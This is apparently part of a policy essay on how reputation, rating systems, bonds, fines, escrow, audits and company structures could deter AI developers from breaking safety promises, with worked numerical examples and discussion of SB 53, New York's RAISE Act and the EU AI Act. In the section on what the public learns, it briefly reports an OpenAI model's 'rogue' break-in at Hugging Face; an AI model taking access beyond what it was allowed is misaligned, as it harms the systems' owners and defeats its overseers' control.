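A reputation that rests on a long record can weaken the incentive that created it. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003), the working version of an article published in 2004, models a company that serves one customer after another. Customers think the company might be the kind that always behaves well, regardless of profit, or an ordinary company that behaves well only when this is profitable. They cannot observe its conduct, and the signals they see, such as whether a product works, are sometimes misleading.

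In their example, an ordinary company earns 2 in a period if it serves a trusting customer well, 3 if it cheats her, and 1 if it cheats a customer who expects to be cheated. Earlier work by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine had shown that a patient enough company can expect to average close to 2 or more, because customers can't rule out that it is the honest kind. Cripps and colleagues prove that this advantage is temporary. Once customers have nearly made up their minds, one more signal hardly changes their beliefs, so a small lapse does the company almost no harm. The company therefore lapses now and then, and over many periods the lapses show up in the statistics, so customers almost certainly learn what kind of company it is.

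If customers count every year equally, a company that has one bad year after twenty clean ones still has a clean record in 95% of its years. If they count only the last three years, the figure is 67%.

The theorem does not hold if customers can see conduct perfectly, because one breach then exposes the company, and fear of that can keep it honest for ever. Cripps and colleagues also suggest that a reputation can last only if something keeps renewing customers' doubt about the company, such as the possibility that it has changed from one kind into the other. AI developers do change as they replace managers, lose researchers and release new models every few months, so customers have good reason to treat old evidence as out of date.

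Hiding part of the record can also keep buyers uncertain about a seller. Ekmekci's *Sustainable reputations with rating systems* (2011) models a market in which a central body sees every past signal, but buyers see only the current rating it issues, which can take a limited number of values. With a suitable rating system, the seller can expect to do almost as well, after any history, as if it could commit in advance to the conduct of its choice. Its reputation lasts because buyers never see enough to become certain. This requires buyers to start out believing that the seller may be the honest kind; otherwise, hiding information achieves nothing that full disclosure could not.

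Forgetting everything after a few years is a much worse way to hide information. *Limited records and reputation bubbles* (Liu and Skrzypacz, 2014) models a market in which new customers see only the last few periods of a company's conduct. Trust grows gradually, even among customers who know for certain that the company is an opportunist. These customers can profit from its good behaviour while its reputation is rising, and their trust helps to inflate a "reputation bubble" at the expense of later customers who know less. Sperisen describes the behaviour in this model as cyclical. The company exploits its reputation at the peak, waits for the lapse to drop out of the record, and starts building trust again.

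Whether such a cycle is profitable depends on how far back customers can look. If they can see only two years, the developer in the example gains 100 from the lapse and loses 87, because it goes without its premium for two years. If they can see three years, the lapse costs it 124, so it earns more by running its tests.

#### Different lifetimes for good and bad records

These models mostly treat praise and blame alike, but *Memory and Markets* (Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo, 2021) lets good and bad records last for different lengths of time. In the model, sellers' quality changes at random over the years, buyers leave truthful feedback, and the average seller's quality is too low for buyers to risk a purchase without more information. If records last forever, trade eventually stops, because every good seller turns bad at some point and gets a negative record. After that nobody buys from it, so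 nobody learns whether it has improved.

Negative records therefore have to expire, but they must last long enough to keep enough bad sellers out of the pool of sellers with no record. Otherwise buyers will not risk buying from anyone in that pool. Positive records must expire quickly because they take good sellers out of the same pool, which makes buyers expect less of the sellers who remain.

Suppose a good product is worth 180 to buyers, a bad one is worth nothing, and each costs the seller 100. Suppose also that two in five sellers are good, a seller's quality resets every five years on average, and each seller has something to sell every two and a half years. Under Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's equations, negative records must then last at least 2.9 years, and about ten years is best for buyers and sellers together. With ten-year negative records, positive ones can last no longer than about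 13 months. In another version of the paper, they describe the best negative records as "long but bounded".

Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's model supports the same asymmetry for a different reason. They are mainly concerned with getting buyers to keep trying uncertain sellers, not with getting trusted sellers to keep making an effort. Their results still hold in an extension that includes effort, if making an effort is easy enough for sellers. They also mention that Ronel Elul and Piero Gottardi recommend the opposite for credit markets, which is to forget defaults and remember repayments for ever. In Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's model, that policy would destroy a market with low average quality. But Elul and Gottardi were studying borrowers' effort, which is closer to the problem with AI developers, so their disagreement is a reason to examine how long-lasting blame affects a company after it has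 been caught.

#### What survives a breach

The speed of updating also determines how much reputation a cheat can keep. When the agents studied by Gatta and colleagues cheat and keep the same name, their rating adjusts to the bad news at the same speed as to any other news. A cheat loses about 2.5% of its business in the next period at a speed of 0.05, and about 29% at 0.5, assuming the depth of its record stays the same. That depth may even grow, because the cheat is still trading and adding to its record.

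Gatta and colleagues found numerically that cheating is generally worthwhile at fewer combinations of rating and depth if cheats have to start again from almost nothing. Their formal proof is narrower, because it assumes that a given reputation is worth the same under both systems.

Updating ratings faster does not reliably remove the temptation. When ratings update very slowly, temptation rises or falls steadily with reputation. As Gatta and colleagues raised the updating speed from 0.001 to 0.2, this steady relationship began to disappear, and a better reputation increased the temptation for some agents and reduced it for others.

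Once a rating body has confirmed a serious breach by an AI developer, it could ignore all earlier praise and grade the company only on what it does afterwards. This would come close to making the developer start again as an unknown company, which nobody can force it to do.

### Problems with slow blame

#### False alarms

Outsiders sometimes blame a company that did nothing wrong. If they wrongly condemn 3% of careful companies each year and never forgive, about a quarter of careful companies will lose their premium within ten years. False alarms also weaken deterrence, because honesty no longer fully protects a company. If a company that skips its tests has a 20% chance of being blamed and one that runs them has a 3% chance, skipping them costs $0.17 \times 500 = 85$, rather than the 100 it would cost without false alarms.

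Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, studied this problem in a simulated online market where language models write the product listings. The platform cannot check whether a listing is true. It sees only complaints, some of which satisfied buyers make by mistake. If it lowers a seller's reputation in proportion to complaints, an honest seller never gets a perfect reputation. Suppose that 5% of honest sales draw a complaint, that the penalty equals the complaint rate, and that a seller regains a quarter of its missing reputation each round. An honest seller's reputation settles at 0.8 out of 1.

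Their solution is to ignore complaints up to roughly the rate an honest seller would get, about 7.5% in their setting, and punish only the excess. They also penalize trusted sellers more heavily, since buyers question these sellers' claims less. A seller with a perfect reputation gets a penalty 4.6 times as large as one with no reputation for the same excess. In the simulation, this penalty worked better than the others they compared for all four language models they tested. But they assumed, and did not measure, the decline in scrutiny that justifies the heavier penalty.

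An AI developer's everyday faults could get a similar allowance. That allowance makes no sense for a broken promise to test a model, a breach that may happen once in several years. In such cases, an investigation has to protect against false alarms, and only confirmed breaches should bring blame that fades slowly.

A long record can also distort honest work. Sperisen describes a model by Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki in which motorists fear a mechanic who replaces every engine. An honest mechanic who happens to see several cars that need new engines will look dishonest. To avoid this, she gives the next car a tune-up even if it needs a new engine. Motorists foresee this and stay away. A developer whose tests keep finding dangerous abilities may be similarly tempted to report a reassuring result to protect its record. The record should therefore distinguish alarming findings from failures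 to act on them.

#### Fear of disclosing incidents

A company that expects years of blame has more reason to keep an incident quiet. *Promoting a Reputation for Quality* (Hauser, 2016) models a firm that can invest in a good product or, as a substitute, suppress news that its product is bad. Unless investment is considerably cheaper than suppression, the firm never invests, and it suppresses bad news while its reputation is high. Buyers expect this and don't trust the firm. The firm might therefore be better off if suppression were harder or if it could promise never to suppress news.

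Whether it makes sense for a developer to disclose an accident can depend on how long the blame lasts. Suppose an accident would cost the developer half of its premium, or 25 a year, and that outsiders have a one-in-five chance of learning about it if the developer says nothing. If the blame is permanent whether the developer discloses the accident or outsiders discover it, disclosing costs 250 and hiding costs 50 on average. Now suppose that customers forgive disclosed accidents at a rate of 0.4 a year but permanently withdraw the whole premium if they discover that the developer hid one. Disclosing then costs 50, and hiding costs 100 on average.

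This quick forgiveness has to be limited to accidents, like the break-ins that Anthropic reported in 2026. If it also covered deliberate violations, a company that gained 100 by skipping its tests and lost 50 by confessing afterwards would still come out ahead. Forgiveness could perhaps still extend to the employee who reports a deliberate violation.

#### Companies with nothing left to lose

If customers never forgive a lapse, a company has the strongest reason to avoid its first one but no reason to avoid a second. The table shows the cost of each lapse if discovery is certain and removes the whole premium. The second lapse happens in the year after customers discover the first.

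| Share of blame that fades each year | First lapse | Second lapse, if recovery merely starts again | Second lapse, if recovery ends for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 250 | 25 | 275 |
| 0.2 | 167 | 33 | 367 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 40 | 440 |

Forgiveness alone does not solve the problem. If a second lapse only delays the company's recovery by a year, the company loses less than the 100 it gains, at every speed in the table. If a second lapse ends the recovery for good, the company has something to protect again, and blame that fades at 10 or 20% a year makes both lapses unprofitable.

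This works only if customers would refuse to forgive a second lapse, which is doubtful in a market with three or four leading suppliers. Any chance to regain a reputation also makes the first lapse more tempting, as it did in Noe and colleagues' experiments. Making recovery slow and demanding limits that effect.

### Rules for AI developers

#### Claims that expire with each model

A developer's safety claims should name the model they describe and lapse when the developer replaces or substantially changes it. Customers would then see when a new or changed model has no published tests. Under this rule, Google would have had to publish new tests of Deep Think in February 2026 or admit that it had none to show.

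Developers update their models constantly, so the rule needs a clear trigger. Otherwise, a company could avoid it by updating a model and keeping the old name. One trigger could be a jump in public test scores, which outsiders can see even when they can't see changes in training. A fixed time limit of perhaps six months would catch gradual changes. A shorter limit would give fresher evidence, but testing would cost more, and companies might run quick, superficial tests.

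Research findings need not expire in this way. A method for detecting deception does not stop working because its inventor releases a new product, although somebody should check that it still works on the new model. But the assumption that the company has used the method should expire.

Claims about the company as a whole, such as how it protects its models from theft, would instead need to be renewed, perhaps once a year. A company that didn't renew a claim would lose the credit automatically, and nobody would have to prove that its security had become worse.

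#### Regular regrading

A rating body would grade developers at least once a year, mainly on evidence from the past year, and use only a few grades. The Future of Life Institute already does something like this with its AI Safety Index. A stricter version would withhold a good grade from any company that supplied no new evidence, regardless of its previous grade.

The grading body would have to publish in advance how quickly grades can rise and fall. If it decided this after each scandal, companies could not know how much a lapse would lower their grades, and they might reasonably suspect it of favouritism. If frequent grading follows a known schedule, companies can be careful only when they expect to be graded, so some checks should come without warning.

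#### A permanent list of broken promises

Each entry on a public list would give the exact wording of the promise, what the company did, the evidence and the company's reply. It would also say whether the company had broken the promise secretly, changed it openly or failed to keep it by mistake, and whether the company reported this itself. Allegations would stay separate until someone had investigated them, and the list would show corrections as prominently as accusations.

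The list should also record which companies have made no promises, so that it doesn't reward vagueness.

A permanent list seems to conflict with the advice that negative records should be "long but bounded", but an entry could stay on the list and stop affecting the company's grade on a stated date, perhaps after ten years. Customers could still hold it against the company, and anyone could use the list to look for patterns, since a second secret breach eight years after the first means more than either does alone.

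Keeping old entries in view has a drawback, because Ekmekci's rating system works by hiding the history behind the grade from buyers, and a public list would show them part of it. But newspapers and researchers' websites already keep that history, so a rating body could not hide it. In AI, many new models and controversies appear each year, so customers are probably more likely to forget a lapse too soon than to remember it for too long.

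#### A stated way to regain trust

After a confirmed breach, the rating body would tell the company what it must do to regain its grade. Waiting should not be enough, because careless companies can wait as well as careful ones. The company might have to explain the breach in public, give outside inspectors access for three years and avoid another breach during that time. It would regain its grade in steps, but would lose the chance to do so if it committed a second secret breach.

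The conditions for regaining trust should be stricter for a company that hid its breach than for one that reported it. They should also depend on who is still in charge. If the managers responsible have left and the new ones open the company to inspection, outsiders have better reason to believe it has changed than if the same people promise to do better.

### Who could run the rules, and who would use them

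The Midas Project could keep the list, and the Future of Life Institute could regrade the companies, although the institute's strong views on AI policy might put off some of the grades' intended users. Neither group can find out what a company does in private. That would take auditors with access to staff and records, or government testers such as the UK AI Security Institute. But a government can also be a company's customer or opponent, as the Pentagon has been of Anthropic, which is a good reason not to let it write the list alone.

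Who pays these bodies could affect how they work. In Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's model, even a profit-seeking monopolist that charges sellers a fee on each sale chooses the rating policy that is best for society, because it can collect all the gains from trade, but the model assumes that the monopolist reports honestly. Credit rating agencies also took fees from the companies they graded, and Mathis and colleagues showed how this can make lenient grades profitable. Funding from buyers would avoid that conflict. It might also change how the ratings are designed, since Ekmekci shows that some rating systems leave almost all buyers better off and the seller worse off.

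Developers might accept such a system voluntarily. Hauser argues that firms may want to hire an outside monitor because they cannot otherwise convince buyers that they aren't suppressing bad news. A developer confident in its safety work could gain from monitoring, especially if its rivals refused. Others would presumably join only if a law or a large customer required it.

Evidence from lending suggests that people act on records while they can see them. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo cite studies which found that removing bankruptcy flags from borrowers' files, or changing how long lenders could see bad records, significantly affected the availability of credit. But lenders lose their own money if they ignore a bad record. A company that buys an AI model may lose nothing when the model helps someone attack a stranger, so it has much less reason to look at the developer's history.

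The most likely users are therefore organisations that already have to justify their choices. A purchasing department could refuse any model whose safety claims had expired. Its staff would only need to compare two dates, while few of them could judge a system card. Insurers could use the list to set prices or exclude risks, and regulators to decide which companies to inspect first. Researchers could check it before choosing an employer. Ordinary subscribers would probably never read it, but they might hear about it when a journalist used it to check a company's latest promise.

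## Bonds and penalties that add to what a company can lose

Customers can punish a company for a lapse only by no longer paying it a premium. If the company gains more from the lapse than it would lose in premiums, it needs something else to lose. A bond is something of value that a company forfeits if a judge finds that it broke a stated promise. The simplest kind is a deposit of money. A fine has much the same effect, and a brand name or a manager's unpaid bonus can also serve as a bond.

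### How large a bond needs to be

Let $B$ be the value of the bond. A company caught in a lapse now loses $B$ as well as part of its premium, so the no-cheating condition becomes

$$s \;\le\; q\left(\frac{L\,\pi}{r} + B\right).$$

The developer in the earlier example earns a premium of 50 a year (in millions of dollars), has a discount rate of 10% and would gain 100 by skipping its safety tests. With a one-in-five chance of discovery and half its premium at stake, worth 250, it expects to lose $0.2 \times 250 = 50$, so reputation alone does not deter it. If it would also forfeit a bond of 250, the loss on discovery rises to 500 and the expected loss to 100, which is just enough to deter it.

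In general, the bond must be at least $s/q - L\pi/r$. The table shows this minimum for the same developer and for a more impatient one.

| Chance of discovery | Bond needed at a discount rate of 10% | Bond needed at a discount rate of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,750 | 1,950 |
| 10% | 750 | 950 |
| 20% | 250 | 450 |
| 40% | 0 | 200 |

Poor checking adds far more to the bond than impatience does. Impatience adds only 200, because a company can lose a deposit at once, whereas it loses a premium over many years.

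No company could post a bond large enough to pay for a catastrophe, but a much smaller one can deter a developer from skipping tests it promised to run. The bond is a penalty for breaking that promise, so the formula doesn't include the harm the tests might have prevented. A bond of 250 would deter this developer even if the tests guarded against a disaster costing trillions, provided somebody checks whether it ran them.

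The objection has more force when the gain is enormous. In the earlier example of a race, a month's lead was worth $10 billion. The bond would have to be almost $50 billion if the chance of discovery were one in five, or about $11 billion if it were 90%. A bond also does nothing about dangers that nobody thought to cover with a promise.

### What makes a bond credible

A bond deters cheating only if the company expects to lose the bond when it cheats and the sum is large compared with the gain. For the company to expect that loss, the bond needs a clear trigger for forfeiture, an independent judge, and terms that the company cannot easily rewrite beforehand.

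A judge can't measure whether a company has kept a promise to develop AI responsibly. xAI's rule against deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a named test was much better, because anyone could compare the model's score with the limit. But xAI then said that the rule did not cover coding models, so a good trigger for a penalty also has to list its exceptions.

The judge should neither gain nor lose by ruling against the company. Wrongful rulings are unfair, and they also weaken the bond. If a careful developer had a 3% chance of losing its bond by mistake, cheating would raise that chance by only 17 percentage points, and the bond in the example would have to rise from 250 to about 340.

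A bond or penalty has to be large compared with the company's gain divided by the chance of discovery, and the company has to pay it soon. If appeals delay a payment of 250 by three years, a company with a discount rate of 50% a year treats it as a loss of only 74.

A developer puts little or nothing at risk by posting a bond if it can shorten a promised period from a month to two weeks the day before a release. One remedy would be to judge each model by the rules in force when its training began. The company could still loosen its rules for later models, and each bond would end when the claims about its model expired.

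Holden Karnofsky objects that rigid promises can commit a company to doing the wrong thing. This objection applies less to bonds, because a company that sincerely believes it must break its promise can do so openly and forfeit the money. But managers may come to see the bond as a fee for breaking promises, which is another reason to make it large.

### What deposits do to honest sellers

Online markets for software agents already use deposits, called stakes. Gatta and colleagues include them in their model of agents that can disappear and return under new names. Each agent puts down a deposit equal to a fixed share of the business that customers entrust to it, and loses the deposit if it cheats.

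In the earlier example, an agent with 100 units of business earned 10 by being honest and 40 by cheating, after paying to get back into business. If it has to put down a deposit of 32 that it loses by cheating, cheating earns only 8. Honesty earns 10 minus the cost of tying up the deposit. If that cost is 5% of the deposit, honesty earns 8.4, slightly more than cheating, even before the agent considers future business.

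Because an honest agent pays this cost in every period and a cheat loses the deposit only once, a larger deposit can make cheating relatively more attractive to a patient agent with a lot of business. But Gatta and colleagues prove that when reputations change very slowly, a larger deposit never makes an honest agent start cheating, as long as the deposit costs less than the agent earns in fees. They leave open what happens if it costs more, and suggest that very large deposits might then be counterproductive.

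Deposits can also make honest agents less diligent. In the model, each new customer requires a larger deposit, so extra business is less profitable and a better rating is worth less. The agent's effort therefore stays the same or falls as the required deposit rises. Gatta and colleagues advise markets to set the smallest deposit that still prevents cheating. They also suggest paying interest on it or accepting assets with few other uses.

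An AI developer could avoid part of this problem by posting a fixed bond that did not grow with its sales. Winning another customer would then be as profitable as it would be without the bond. But a company short of cash might still have less to spend on safety research while its money was tied up in the bond.

In Gatta and colleagues' model, a cheat always loses its deposit. Shi, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *AME*, simulated a market where the operator checks only some of the work. Their 100 simulated computer owners took on jobs such as training image models, and learned by trial and error over 500 rounds whether to do all the work or skip some of it. With no checks or penalties, the honesty rate fell to 1.2%. Deposits and random checks on 10% of jobs raised it to 89.1%. When future income also depended on each owner's record, it reached 95.7%, about the same as checking 14% of jobs without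 using records would have achieved.

When the operator checked fewer than 5% of jobs, even a deposit of 15 times the payment for a job did not make honesty profitable in 99% of the simulated cases. Under the paper's formula, a larger deposit would have worked, so the limit is how large a deposit is practical. This is only an illustration from another market, because an operator can easily repeat a small computing job but not a safety test that a developer should have run before a release last year.

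### A brand name as a bond

A company that sells several products under one name puts all of them at risk when it adds another. *Umbrella Branding as a Signal of New Product Quality* (Wernerfelt, 1988) presents a model in which a firm can use the name of an established product as a bond for a new one. If the new product disappoints, customers may conclude that both are bad.

Some evidence suggests that customers do react like this. Rasmusen's *Leveraging of Reputation through Umbrella Branding* cites a study of a grocery company that put its well-known brand name on a new product. After the new product failed, existing customers of the original product bought less of it.

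In Rasmusen's own 2016 model, selling products under a shared name gives a firm more reason to be honest only if at least one product sells for more than the minimum price needed to keep the firm honest. Suppose competition has pushed the price of each product down to that minimum. If cheating on one product gains the firm 44 and costs it 44, cheating on two gains 88 and costs 88, so the shared name adds nothing. A monopolist charges more than the minimum, so it can use the spare profit from one product as a bond for another, which costs it nothing as long as it doesn't cheat.

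A large spare profit can act as a strong bond. Suppose a developer also runs a search engine with a spare profit of $1 billion a year, and would lose 2.5% of that profit if customers learned it had skipped safety tests and left. That loss of $25 million a year is worth $250 million at a discount rate of 10%, which makes the spare profit as good as the bond in the first example.

#### Do Google, Microsoft and Meta have more to lose?

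Google, Microsoft and Meta all earn large profits outside AI, so they could lose more than a company that sells only AI. Whether they would lose more after a safety lapse depends on what customers infer from it. Google's search users would probably not react if the company skipped testing whether its AI helps people make biological weapons. Microsoft is probably more exposed, because the same business customers buy its office software, cloud storage and AI. If its AI assistant leaked their files, they might well reconsider buying its other products. Meta's users probably didn't join its social networks because they thought the company was careful, so it may have little trust to lose there.

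Rasmusen also cites Hongbin Cai and Ichiro Obara, who found that a larger firm can be more tempted to cheat in a few of its markets because those markets make up a smaller share of its sales. The available safety grades don't suggest that size makes companies more careful. The Future of Life Institute graded Anthropic and OpenAI above Google DeepMind and Meta in 2026, although the grades mostly measured what companies disclose.

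Google and Microsoft seem to have more to lose from failures that hurt their own customers, but not much more from failures that hurt strangers. Their wealth matters more in court, because a court can take money from any part of the company.

A bond that only a monopolist can offer favours big incumbents. In Rasmusen's model, the monopolist can use its name to drive competitive firms out of a second market. Customers sometimes gain anyway, because two such monopolists may compete with each other, or because no firm could credibly promise good quality before the monopolist entered.

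### Fines for breaking a published framework

California's law SB 53, enacted in September 2025, makes a developer's own safety framework something like a bonded promise. It applies most fully to developers of very large models with revenue above $500 million a year, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The state can fine these developers for breaking their published framework, even if nobody is harmed, and for materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. The law excuses statements that were made in good faith and reasonable at the time.

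New York enacted its RAISE Act in December 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it. IAPP's *The new frontier* describes how the amendment moved the law towards California's. The EU AI Act allowed the European Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2026.

The table compares the largest fines with Anthropic's revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $180 million a day. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) gives the fine amounts for the two states.

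| Law | Maximum fine | Time in which Anthropic takes in that much |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| New York, RAISE Act | $3 million for a repeat violation | 24 minutes |
| EU AI Act | 3% of the previous year's worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more | 11 days, at the previous year's rate |

A $1 million bond would hardly affect the developer in the first example. Reputation alone deters gains of up to $50 million, and SB 53 would raise this to $50.2 million. The law does not define what counts as one violation, so the state could count several, but it would need 250 to close the gap.

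The European fine is large enough to matter. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level for a year, 3% would be about $2 billion. But the fine is based on the previous year's revenue, which is much lower for a company growing this fast. The Commission can also restrict a model or order it withdrawn from the European market, which could cost a developer more than the fine.

#### Who judges, and what the public learns

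Only California's attorney general can sue to collect fines under SB 53, so customers and victims depend on the state to act. No company appears to have been fined under the law so far. New York put its oversight office in its Department of Financial Services, which has a reputation for aggressive enforcement of cybersecurity rules, according to the National Law Review. Regulators there can also write detailed rules under New York's law.

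Even a small fine could have a large effect if customers believed an official finding more readily than a critic's accusation. Suppose a ruling made the developer in the example lose its whole premium instead of half. Its expected loss would rise from 50 to 100, and it would need no bond.

SB 53 gives up some of this advantage by keeping reports of serious incidents confidential. From 2027, the state will publish only anonymous annual summaries. The law also defines these incidents narrowly, with most kinds requiring death, injury or catastrophic damage. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face fell outside the law. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, called that a mistake. The state could still fine a company for an incident like this if it showed that the company had broken its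 own framework.

SB 53 probably does more to increase the chance that violations are discovered. It protects safety staff who report violations to the attorney general, lets them sue a company that retaliates, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. Companies may black out sensitive parts of their published documents but must keep the full versions for five years, so an investigator can later check what they removed.

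#### Rewriting the promise, or promising less

The easiest way for a company to escape SB 53 is to weaken its framework. The law requires the company to publish a changed framework, with its reasons, within 30 days, but does not require advance notice or forbid weakening a promise shortly before a release. A company that kept the old version on its website while following a weaker one might be making a misleading statement, but proving this would require evidence of when its managers changed the rules.

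Larger fines would give companies more reason to avoid specific promises. If each one could cost a company $500 million, its lawyers would advise it to make as few as possible. Anthropic may already have done something like this when it wrote a separate, thinner framework to satisfy SB 53.

Lawmakers can set minimum contents for safety frameworks. This would reduce what a company could save by cheating, as a minimum standard does in Shapiro's model. But AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. As a compromise, the law could set a few basic requirements, such as testing every new model, and leave the methods to the companies.

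Customers could also reward bonded promises and ignore unbonded ones. A company that promised little would then avoid fines but earn no premium for its caution. This might work with large business customers, whose lawyers can read a framework, but hardly at all with consumers.

#### How lasting the laws are

Legislators can also change a penalty. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 became weaker before it passed, after lobbying by the technology industry. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a draft federal act that would override state laws on AI model development for three years. It had not been formally introduced by early December 2026, but a company that expects it to pass has less reason to fear a California fine.

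California may become stricter. On 7 December, legislators introduced AB 1, which would strengthen SB 53. They also introduced SB 27, which would make developers spend a minimum amount on safety and security, wait before using new models for AI research, and limit the share of their computing power used for that research. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports both bills and says AB 1 would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been. He says he would not have endorsed anything like SB 27 a year earlier, for fear that the state would apply it badly or too aggressively.

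### Liability and compulsory insurance

A court can also make a company pay for the harm it causes. The advantage of liability over a fine for a broken promise is that a company can't avoid it by promising less. But SB 53 does not add to companies' liability because, according to Winshell, legislators traded away liability provisions to pass the law.

Liability is a weak deterrent against rare harms because a company pays only after someone is hurt. If skipping safety tests gains a developer $100 million and raises the chance of a $2 billion court judgment by one percentage point, the expected cost is only $20 million. A victim would also have to trace the harm to that company's model and show that the company was at fault. A fine for skipping the tests avoids both problems because it applies whether or not the model hurts anyone.

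Compulsory insurance would ensure that victims got at least some money if the company went bankrupt. On its own, it can make a company less careful, because the insurer pays for part of the damage. It encourages care only if the insurer inspects the company and charges it more for taking risks. In the example, skipping the tests adds $20 million to the expected claims. An insurer that noticed would raise the premium by about that much, so managers would have to pay now for a distant risk.

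That charge is still only a fifth of what the developer gains, so insurance would have to be combined with something else. Insurers also have few past AI accidents to base prices on and, as Anthropic has warned, might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Governments would have to bear the losses insurers couldn't cover, or make developers share them, as American nuclear operators do. After a large enough accident at one plant, all the operators have to contribute, which gives each of them a reason to worry about the others' safety.

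A company should not be able to insure the bond. If an insurer refunded the $250 million, breaking the promise would cost the company only a higher premium the next time it bought cover.

### Money in escrow

In escrow, a neutral party holds money until somebody decides who should have it. A developer could deposit $250 million with a bank, name the tests it will run before its next release, and let an independent panel decide whether it ran them. No leading developer appears to have done this, although doing so would require no new law.

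The four requirements are easier to meet in a private contract than in a statute. The contract can define the trigger for one model and forbid changes until that model is released. Both sides can agree on the judges in advance. The developer pays up front, so it can't keep the money in its business through years of appeals.

Customers could also use a voluntary deposit to tell careful companies from careless ones, because a careless company is more likely to lose it. Suppose a developer deposits $250 million, which earns 4% a year but could have earned 10% elsewhere. The lost return is $15 million a year. A careful company with a 3% annual chance of losing the deposit by mistake expects to lose another $7.5 million a year, for a total cost of $22.5 million. A careless company with a 20% chance expects to lose another $50 million, for a total of $65 million. If customers will pay an extra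 $60 million a year to a company that posts a deposit, only the careful company gains by posting one.

Small developers would struggle to find $250 million, while Anthropic takes in that much in about a day and a half. A flat deposit would therefore protect rich companies from competition. Under the formula, however, a company that gains less from a lapse needs a smaller bond. Setting the deposit in proportion to revenue would roughly approximate this. A small company could also pay a financial firm to guarantee the deposit, as builders commonly do for large projects, and a guarantor that had inspected the company's work might charge little.

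If a forfeited deposit goes to the judges' own organisation, they have a reason to find the company guilty, so a public fund for safety research would be a safer recipient. The contract could also set aside part of the money for an employee who exposes a breach. If this raised the chance of discovery from 20% to 40%, reputation alone would deter the lapse in the example, and the company might never forfeit anything.

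### Outside verification

Every kind of bond depends on somebody finding out what the company did. An Illinois law, signed on 6 July 2026 and effective from January 2027, is the first in the country to require independent safety audits of leading AI developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Campaigners had wanted the same requirement in California and New York, but it was dropped from both laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. OpenAI has endorsed the three state laws as the basis for a national standard.

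PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports on a California proposal to station independent auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models. An auditor who works there every day is more likely to notice that a month of testing has become two weeks than one who visits once a year and sees mainly documents the company has prepared. But such auditors might grow close to the people they watch, so they would need to rotate and report to someone outside the company.

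Under SB 53, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), companies design their own precautions and the government can verify their claims. The report says California still needs to strengthen the network of people and organisations able to do the verifying. Independence will be hard to maintain in such a small field. Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Moves like these are legal and often sensible, but an auditor who hopes for a job at the company being audited has a reason to be lenient. A waiting period before auditors can join a company they have assessed would help.

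Developers could also create a standards body that inspects its members and fines them, as American stockbrokers have done. Careful companies would have good reason to support one, since they suffer when a rival damages the industry's reputation. Engineers from competing companies would also know where to look for shortcuts. But the members would fund the body and write its rules, and three or four dominant companies might agree to overlook each other's lapses. It would be safer for the body to collect evidence and hold members' deposits while outsiders decided the cases.

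### Company structures as bonds

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could plausibly judge whether the company has kept its safety promises, since they have no financial stake in it. But the trust is not a bond, because no rule sets what Anthropic or its managers would lose if the company broke a promise. The trustees could respond to a breach by replacing directors, or accept management's explanation and do nothing.

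Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could also change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. It meant this as a safeguard in case the trust performed badly, but shareholders could use the same provision to remove trustees who were doing their job.

A judge with formal power may also be unable to use it. OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but he returned within days of the staff's threat to quit. The board hadn't accused him of breaking a specific safety promise, so the case shows little about how staff would react to a proven breach, but it does show that a board can be afraid to impose a penalty that might destroy the company. A penalty that takes some of the managers' money but leaves the company running is easier to impose.

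Deferred pay could penalize managers who break safety promises. Noe and colleagues proposed it for managers whose customers can judge the product later, but for rare dangers the pay would have to depend on whether the company kept its promises. Suppose a manager would get a $1 million bonus for launching on time, and there is a one-in-five chance that anyone will find out she skipped tests to do it. To offset the bonus, she needs at least $5 million of unpaid salary or shares at risk, which she must lose even if she has moved to another company. Anthropic could adopt such a rule and let its trust decide when a manager had broken a promise, so the trustees could impose a penalty without dismissing anyone.
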